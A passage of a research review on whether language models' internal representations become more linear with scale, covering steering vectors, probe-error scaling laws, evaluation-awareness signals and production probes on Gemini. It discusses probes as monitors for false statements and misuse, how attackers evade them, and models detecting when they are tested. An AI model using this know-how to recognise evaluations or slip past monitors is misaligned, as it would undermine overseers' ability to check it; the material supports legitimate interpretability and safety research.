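A single behaviour is also weak evidence of a general trend. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The share of test questions that the vector moved in the wrong direction ranged from 3% for some behaviours to half for others. Because behaviours vary this much within one model, another behaviour could easily have shown a different trend across the three Llama 2 sizes.

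Refusal is a special case in chat models because post-training teaches it directly. If larger chat models are more likely to refuse, the same internal shift has a smaller effect on their probability of refusal. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1. A model that refuses with probability 0.80 drops by 20 points to 0.60, while one at 0.95 drops by 7.5 points and one at 0.99 by less than 2. This could produce the whole downward trend even if the vector had the same internal effect in every model. It would also explain why Ali and colleagues found steering away from refusal more effective than steering towards it at all three sizes, since a model that already refuses almost always can't refuse much more often. Measuring log-odds instead of probabilities would largely remove this problem.

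The two trends therefore do not directly contradict each other. Researchers could settle the question by steering many behaviours in base and chat models from one family, using the best layer and strength for each model.

### Newer tests with larger models

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use a method that removes two of these problems. They add a vector at every layer instead of at just one, which should make dilution less important, and they choose the strength separately for each concept and model. In UC San Diego's later account of this work, *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, the researchers report that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". This is evidence against a general decline with size. But newer models also have different training data and post-training, so size may not explain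 all of the improvement.

Larger models may still recover from steering more often. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated subject, such as body positions. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which describe hidden states as sums of a few features from a long list. For each feature, they set the strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance, so the larger model had no advantage at the start.

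When steered, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. It restarted this way and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for the other four models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained such a restart. When instructed to stop and return to the question if it went off topic, the steered 70B model restarted and improved its answer in 14.8% of responses.

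This recovery is partly a reaction to the off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70B model an off-topic beginning, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in the same comparison. But the text doesn't fully explain the recovery, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a correction than after an equally long on-topic beginning supplied by the researchers.

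McKenzie and colleagues can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model at a layer 41% of the way up, compared with 48 to 62% for the other models. Gemma-2-27B's recovery rate was no higher than the low rate of the smaller models, so the results look more like a property of one model than a steady trend with size. Even the 70B model explicitly corrected itself with success in only 4% of responses, so recovery was far from a general defence against steering.

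A small experiment in the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) found a clearer decline when the target was a false fact. Models were asked what kind of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and steered with the difference between "owl" and "hawk". Smaller Gemma 3 models answered "owl" at steering strengths that barely reduced their performance on five coding questions. Larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions showed the same pattern in the three smaller models. The post suggests that larger models may recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so a single vector can't easily override them.

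The forum test is too small to establish a trend. In the discussion below the post, another researcher reported no clear limit in models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters, using a method that steers through the model's weights. Still, the redundancy explanation fits Billa's results. Billa's vectors also pushed models towards wrong answers, but mostly at late layers, after much of the recall had probably finished. A false fact may be hard to insert while a large model can still recall the true one, but easier to insert just before the output.

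### When one direction steers badly

Because steering adds the same vector to every input, it should work best when all the contrasting pairs differ in the same direction. Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with higher agreement, and it shifted fewer of the model's answers in the wrong direction. Overall, it shifted the answers to about a third of the questions in the wrong direction.

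Low agreement also makes the vector shorter. If every difference has length ℓ and the average cosine is c, then

‖v‖ = c · ℓ

because the parts that point in other directions cancel. With c = 0.2, the vector has only a fifth of the length of a typical difference. Making it longer restores the force of the push but not its accuracy. If the right direction for a particular question is more than 90 degrees from the average, a stronger vector only pushes that question further the wrong way.

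The signal and interaction parts from the solvable models show what this means for direction consistency. Suppose that half the pairs come from each of two contexts. The interaction cancels in the average, and each context's direction has a cosine with the steering vector of

c = 1 / √(1 + ν)

where ν is again the ratio of interaction to signal. When ν is 1, the two contexts have perpendicular directions, yet c is still 0.71. Directional agreement can therefore look fairly high even if a probe trained in one context would fail in the other.

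Braun also projected the hidden states onto the steering direction. Positive and negative examples formed separate groups for behaviours that steered well, but overlapped for those that steered badly. Yet trained classifiers found directions that separated the examples with little or no overlap, even for behaviours that steered badly. As in Billa's experiments, a probe's near-perfect accuracy was a poor predictor of the steering vector's effect.

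Braun compared seven kinds of prompt to test whether better training examples would help. The resulting vectors for one behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly best, and they mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. This suggests that the difficulty comes from how the model represents some behaviours. Braun concludes that these representations are too nonlinear for a constant vector, but the same failures would occur if the model represented a behaviour linearly with a different direction in each context.

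How well separation predicts steering is still uncertain. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found no relationship between the two across its 50 behaviours, and Braun's results come from one model. If directional agreement rises with size, larger models should be easier to steer with a single vector, but testing this requires measuring agreement and steering together at several sizes.

A direction that steers a model well doesn't necessarily stand for one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four lengths. This would be impossible if the vector's length only set the intensity of one concept. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt searched specifically for vectors that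 behave this way, so vectors made by averaging contrasting examples may behave more predictably. The results still show that a network can respond very nonlinearly to movement along one direction.

### Carrying a steering vector from a small model to a large one

If models of different sizes share linear structure, a simple map should convert a steering vector from one into a working vector for the other. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such a map exists between models with the same tokenizer and training data:

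h_large ≈ A · h_small + p

Here A is a matrix and p is a fixed offset, which together make an affine map. Bello and colleagues fitted the map between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using hidden states from ten million tokens of general text, so it was not trained specifically on the behaviours they later steered.

A refusal vector built in the small model and converted for the large one reduced refusals of harmful requests about as much as a vector built in the large model itself, across a range of strengths. The test used 15 responses at each strength, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Converted vectors for writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French also worked.

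For 13 further behaviours, Bello and colleagues compared the large model's answers when steered with the converted vector to its answers when steered with its own vector. They measured the difference between the model's preferences for two possible answers. The average correlation across questions ranged from 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching.

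These correlations probably overstate the success of the conversion, because the same large model answers the same questions in both cases, and it favours one answer to some questions whichever vector is used. At zero strength, the correlation would be exactly 1 even for a random vector. Comparing the changes that the two vectors cause would be a stricter test.

Bello and colleagues also found that a linear map could reconstruct the small model's 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from the large model's features with a total error of about 114. Such features normally have length 1, which makes their total length √16,384 = 128. Even if the two sets of features were unrelated, a fit with 3,584 numbers per feature would remove about 22% of the squared length by chance and leave an error of about 113. The reported error is close to this, so the evidence for shared structure rests on the steering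 results.

Those results suggest that some directions have similar effects in the two models. They don't show that either model represents concepts linearly, because an affine map can also map a nonlinear representation from one model to the other. For example, if the small model places the days of the week around a circle, the map turns the circle into an ellipse, and no single direction represents the day in either model. The results also don't show that the larger model is more linear, because the map's outputs span at most 2,304 of that model's 3,584 dimensions, which leaves out any representations that exist only in the other dimensions.

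The successful transfers were all between two models, one about four times the size of the other. Bello and colleagues note that concurrent work by another group found mixed or negative results for affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear map. They also leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, and whether vectors can be transferred between model families with different tokenizers.

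## Can the trends be extended to frontier models?

Frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, are mostly closed. Outside researchers can send them text but can't read their hidden states, so they have to extend trends from smaller, open models. A trend is a good basis for this only if it also predicts the linearity of representations in models that weren't used to fit it.

### Forecasts checked against larger models

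Wu and Wei tested whether their size law could predict the probe error of larger models. For each combination of probe, task and model family, they fitted the law to at least three of the smallest models, recorded a forecast for the next size, and then compared it with the measured error. Only Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have enough sizes for this test, and two-thirds of the 72 forecasts are for Qwen2.5. The forecast was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%.

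Neighbouring models in a family often have similar errors, so even a forecast of no change can be close. Wu and Wei therefore compared the law with the assumption that the next model would have the same error as the largest one measured so far. The law was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for assuming no change. The 95% interval for this difference is 8 to 39 percentage points. The law was closer in 49 of the 72 forecasts, and assuming no change did at least as well in the other 23.

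The law's advantage is clearer over a longer range. Wu and Wei fitted it to the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and forecast the four larger ones in 11 combinations of probe and task:

| Model forecast | Size relative to the 3B model | Size law within 0.02 | No change within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5 times | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 14B | 4.8 times | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
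| 32B | 10.6 times | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 72B | 23.5 times | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

The law was about as reliable for the 72B model as for the 7B model. For the two largest models, 68% of its forecasts were within 0.02, compared with 23% when assuming no change. These figures come from only 22 forecasts in one model family, and the 95% interval for the difference is 9 to 77 percentage points. The shape of the curve seems to matter more than the details of the fit. A straight line through the 1.5B and 3B models on logarithmic axes was within 0.02 in 59% of cases. A line through all three models was within 0.02 in only 14% of cases when fitted to the error itself instead of its logarithm.

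A tolerance of 0.02 is generous when the measured error is small. The measured error for truth on the 72B model is 0.056, so a forecast could be off by a third of that value and still count as a success.

The laws are less accurate at forecasting how many labels a probe needs. Across all training set sizes, the forecasts for the 32B and 72B models were within 0.02 of the measured error in 39% of 214 cases. The forecasts can still be useful for planning. From the five smaller models, Wu and Wei predicted that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe for truth on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

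The laws fitted to Qwen2.5 base models overstated the post-trained models' error in all 56 combinations of model size and number of labels, by 0.084 on average, because post-training had made truth easier to read, especially with few labels. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law to smaller post-trained models instead, its forecast for the next size was within 0.02 in all four cases with 100,000 labels, while assuming no change was that accurate in two. Smaller post-trained models are therefore a better basis for these forecasts than base models, though this test covers only the last-token probe for truth in one model family.

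### A dispute over evaluation awareness

Researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it, shows a trend that could be extended. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of this ability in the hidden states of models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal grows with model size according to a power law, and suggest using this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

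They started from 203 short contrasting questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. At every layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for deployment from the average for testing. They then used the resulting direction to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as typical of testing or of deployment. A prompt's score is its average position along the direction, and each model's result comes from its best layer.

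The evidence for a power law is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues report 15 models but name only ten outside Qwen, and of those, only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes. They draw a smoothed line through the results but don't give an exponent or test the line on a model left out of the fit. They exclude Qwen from the main analysis because its results look anomalous and other studies have found benchmark questions in its training data. Their appendix shows that the signal doesn't grow with size in Qwen2.5. Excluding a family partly because of its unusual results makes the trend look more general than it is.

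Their measure is also unsuitable for a long extrapolation. It is the distance between AUROC and 0.5, and because that distance can't exceed 0.5, a growing power law must eventually stop fitting. The measure also gives an AUROC of 0.2 the same score as one of 0.8, although 0.2 means that the direction is reversed on the new prompts.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used nearly the same procedure on 11 models, with more sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from testing or deployment. In the table, a layer position of 0 is the bottom of the model and 1 is the top.

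| Model | Highest AUROC | Position of best layer | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
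| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

AUROC does not rise steadily with size in any family. In Qwen2.5 it rises, falls and then partly recovers, while in Gemma 2 it falls throughout. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.026, so the difference between the two largest Qwen2.5 models could easily be chance. The drops from 3B to 7B in Qwen2.5 and from 2B to 27B in Gemma 2 are too large to be likely by chance.

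Familiarity with the benchmark probably doesn't explain these patterns. Manek gave the models the first 60% of each question and found that their continuations rarely resembled the rest. The models also predicted the benchmark's text slightly less well than similar text from another part of the same dataset. Neither check can rule out that a model learned about AI evaluations in general from its training data.

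The two studies don't contradict each other about any particular model. Qwen2.5 is the only family that both tested, and neither found steady growth there. Otherwise they tested different generations, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 in one study and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 in the other. The signal could grow in Gemma 3 and shrink in Gemma 2. If so, nobody could use either trend to forecast the next family.

### What the awareness scores measure

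Even the fall in Gemma 2 is hard to interpret, because the signs appear to be reversed. Manek defines the direction as the average for evaluation minus the average for deployment, but treats deployment as the positive class when calculating AUROC. If the subtraction is in that order, a high AUROC means that deployment prompts score higher along the supposed evaluation direction. Manek warns against interpreting the sign, because the direction comes from the token that answers a question, while the score comes from an average over a whole prompt. Still, the fall from 0.756 to 0.586 could mean either that the signal weakens with size or that the direction becomes less reversed. Manek also reports the highest AUROC, so a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 would never count as the best one, although it would under Chaudhary and colleagues' measure.

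Manek also emphasises that the best layer moves from near the top of the smaller models to near the bottom of the larger ones. One suggested explanation is that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly and so make it available earlier. A simpler explanation is that the scores at the lowest layers reflect the choice of words. Manek numbers the layers from 1 and reads the input to each layer, so the best position in Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, would be the input to the first one. There, each hidden state is just the fixed vector for one token, and since the direction comes from the answer token, it could be little more than the difference between the vectors for "A" and "B". Such a direction can separate the prompts only by the words they contain. If the numbering is off by one, a single layer has processed the text, which still leaves little room for an abstract concept.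 Training a classifier on only the words of each prompt would test this explanation.

Both studies take a direction from one dataset and apply it to another without retraining, so they measure direction consistency. Wu and Wei train their probes on the task itself, with up to a million labels, and mostly measure readability. A larger model could make the difference between testing and deployment easier to read in each dataset while the directions from the two datasets agree less. Heidari and colleagues found that a direction for being tested separated two kinds of text in OLMo-3 at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, which doesn't rule this out either.

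To tell these cases apart, a researcher would train one probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset and compare its score with the transferred direction's score at each model size. If both scores fall, the concept has become harder to read. If only the transferred score falls, the direction has become less consistent. The dataset's 400 prompts are probably too few, since probes on small models can need thousands of labels to get close to their lowest error.

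### Extending the truth law to a trillion parameters

The largest model in Wu and Wei's comparison has 72.7 billion parameters. With unrounded constants, their law for truth on Qwen2.5 gives the following error at a trillion:

E(1,000) = 0.147 × 1,000^(−0.216) ≈ 0.033

A trillion parameters is about 14 times 72.7 billion, or about 3.8 doublings. That is a smaller jump than the factor of 24 between the 3B and 72B models in the forecasts above, so the distance alone is no reason to reject the calculation. But those forecasts stayed within one model family, and a frontier model belongs to a different one.

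The table starts from the measured error of the largest Qwen2.5 model, 0.056, and applies each family's rate of decline for the CC++ probe.

| Family that supplies the rate | Error after each doubling | Share of the 72B error left at a trillion | Error at a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | × 0.76 | 35% | 0.020 |
| Gemma-4 | × 0.79 | 41% | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 | × 0.86 | 57% | 0.032 |
| OLMo-3 | × 0.89 | 64% | 0.036 |
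| Ministral-3 | × 0.93 | 76% | 0.043 |

The Qwen2.5 row gives 0.032 instead of 0.033 because the 72B model's measured error is slightly below the fitted line. The rates for the last-token probe vary even more, and between 29% and 86% of the error would remain.

These numbers show how uncertain the extrapolation is and aren't forecasts for any real model. The extremes come from the rates for Qwen3.5 and Ministral-3, which are based on models with at most 9 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. Even for Qwen2.5, an ordinary regression on the seven models gives a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.05 for a new model with a trillion parameters, and this assumes that the power law continues.

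The difference between 0.020 and 0.043 is substantial for a monitor. Suppose the probe's scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal spread, and the developer lets it wrongly flag 1% of true statements. At the 72B model's error of 0.056, the probe would catch about 47% of false statements. At a trillion parameters, it would catch about 54% if the error falls at the slowest rate in the table, to 0.043, and about 72% if it falls at the fastest, to 0.020.

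The error can also level off above zero instead of continuing to follow a power law. Wu and Wei looked for such a limit by fitting two other formulas that include one. The estimated limit was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on policy violations. The uncertainty was larger for two tasks, with intervals reaching 0.023 for policy violations under one formula and 0.033 for prompt injection under the other. A limit of that size would barely be noticeable at the sizes of today's open models but could account for much of the error at a trillion parameters.

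Wrong test labels create such a limit even if the model is perfect. If a share ε of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a probe that always recognises the concept has an AUROC of 1 − ε, so its measured error is ε. Extended to a trillion parameters, the Qwen2.5 lines for general harm and policy violations give errors of 0.003 and 0.042. If 1% of the test labels were wrong, an error of 0.003 could not be observed.

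There is no comparable calculation for the other meanings of "more linear". Wu and Wei found no nonlinear gap for truth that could shrink with size. Direction consistency has been measured at too few model sizes to fit a scaling law, and the steering trends in Pythia and Llama 2 are opposite.

### Whether parameter count is the right scale

The calculation also assumes that we know a model's size and that size is what matters. Developers often don't disclose the size of frontier models, and if a model uses a mixture of experts, we have to decide which parameters to count. Wu and Wei could compare two mixture-of-experts models with ordinary models from the same family. The mixture-of-experts models had equivalent sizes about 60 to 70% of the way from their active to their total parameter count, on a logarithmic scale. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them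 active, the same rule gives an equivalent size of 300 to 400 billion. The Qwen2.5 line then predicts an error of 0.040 to 0.043 instead of 0.033.

This rule does not necessarily hold in other families. Wu and Wei also tested three mixture-of-experts models with about three billion active parameters each, and the one with the most total parameters had the highest error on truth. Kimi-Linear, with 48 billion parameters, had an error of 0.092. Nemotron-3 Nano and Nemotron-3.5 Lightning, with 30 billion each, had errors of 0.058 and 0.070.

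A model's size can't be inferred from its training compute alone, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and considers compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 167 trillion tokens and one with a trillion trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore both use about 10²⁶ operations. We can infer little from the 10²⁶ limit about where a Claude model would be on Wu and Wei's graph.

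Changes in algorithms could also alter the probe error at a given size. Truth was about as readable in Qwen3.5 at eight billion parameters as in Qwen2.5 at 72 billion, so a new generation can improve readability as much as a ninefold increase in size. If frontier developers have improved their methods more than the makers of open models have, a law based on parameter count would overstate the probe error in frontier models.

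Pretraining loss may be a better scale than parameter count because it also changes when a developer improves the data or trains for longer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well a pretrained model compresses text, and notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In OLMo-3, probe error for truth fell during pretraining while parameter count stayed the same, and a law based on loss might capture that change. Wu and Wei suggest a law that combines model size with training length, which would also account for changes during training.

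Loss is also a limited measure because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, lists the same loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but these models scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning may affect probes less than capabilities. In OLMo-3, training after supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the error for truth when the probe was trained on a million labels, although with 1,000 labels preference tuning still lowered the error in the 7B model. However, 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, so results from OLMo-3 may not apply to Claude.

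Loss values are also hard to compare between developers, because each measures them on its own text. A law based on loss would therefore need separate constants for each developer, much as Wu and Wei's law needs them for each family. Even within one company, the relation between loss and other properties can change. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. The company's capability scores didn't accelerate as much.

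### Probes on Gemini

Developers can test probes on frontier models directly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because attackers' requests can closely resemble legitimate computer security work. Google used the findings to deploy such probes in public versions of Gemini.

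The best probes detected harmful requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro did when prompted to classify them, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for the roughly 8% of requests where the probe was uncertain lowered the error further, although the error bars were wide.

These results show that classifiers requiring little compute can detect a complicated concept from a middle layer of a frontier model, but not that the concept has a single direction. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected passes each token's hidden state through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens using ten sets of weights, and takes the highest value. Its success is therefore evidence that the concept can be decoded from that layer, though not necessarily by a linear probe.

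Probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. At first sight, this suggests that the direction for harmful intent changes with the length of the text. But the way a probe combines its token scores can cause the same failure when the direction stays the same. The simplest probe in the study averages them:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the hidden state of token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose that 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a text of 200 tokens, the average is 2, and the probe detects the request. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.94, which is hardly different from a harmless text. The hidden states of the harmful tokens haven't changed, and neither has the direction.

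Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by using the highest token score instead of the average. However, longer harmless texts are then more likely to trigger a false alarm, because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, a harmless text of 100,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 63% of the time. A threshold chosen on short texts may therefore be too low for long ones, even when the probe's direction transfers perfectly.

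Changing how the probe combines scores wasn't enough for every new kind of input. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe also needs training data from varied sources to generalize, and they didn't fully solve the problem for jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. Attackers who adapted their requests to the probe still often succeeded. These failures could occur because the concept's direction differs between contexts, or because attackers find inputs that hide the concept from the probe. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to retrain a probe on each kind of input and compare its direction with the original one.

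The CC++ probe also comes from work on protecting deployed models. Cunningham and colleagues developed it to detect jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues cite this work as evidence that probes are a promising and inexpensive way to detect misuse.

Results from a single model can't establish a trend. Gemini 2.5 Flash might be easy to probe because of its size, its training data or its post-training, or because the task is easier than it looks. Comparing its results with those for Qwen2.5 wouldn't help much, since the studies use different tasks, probes and error measures.

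A developer could measure the trend by running the same probes on several of its own models. Anthropic has already made a similar comparison of behaviour. According to 机器之心, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through the same round of post-training but started from increasingly large and capable pretrained models. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku to 2.67 for Fable. But Fable also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have affected its behaviour.

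Training linear and nonlinear probes on one context and testing them on others, in the same four models, would show whether readability, the nonlinear gap and direction consistency change with scale at the frontier. Anthropic could plot the results against the pretraining losses it has already released, so it wouldn't have to disclose parameter counts.
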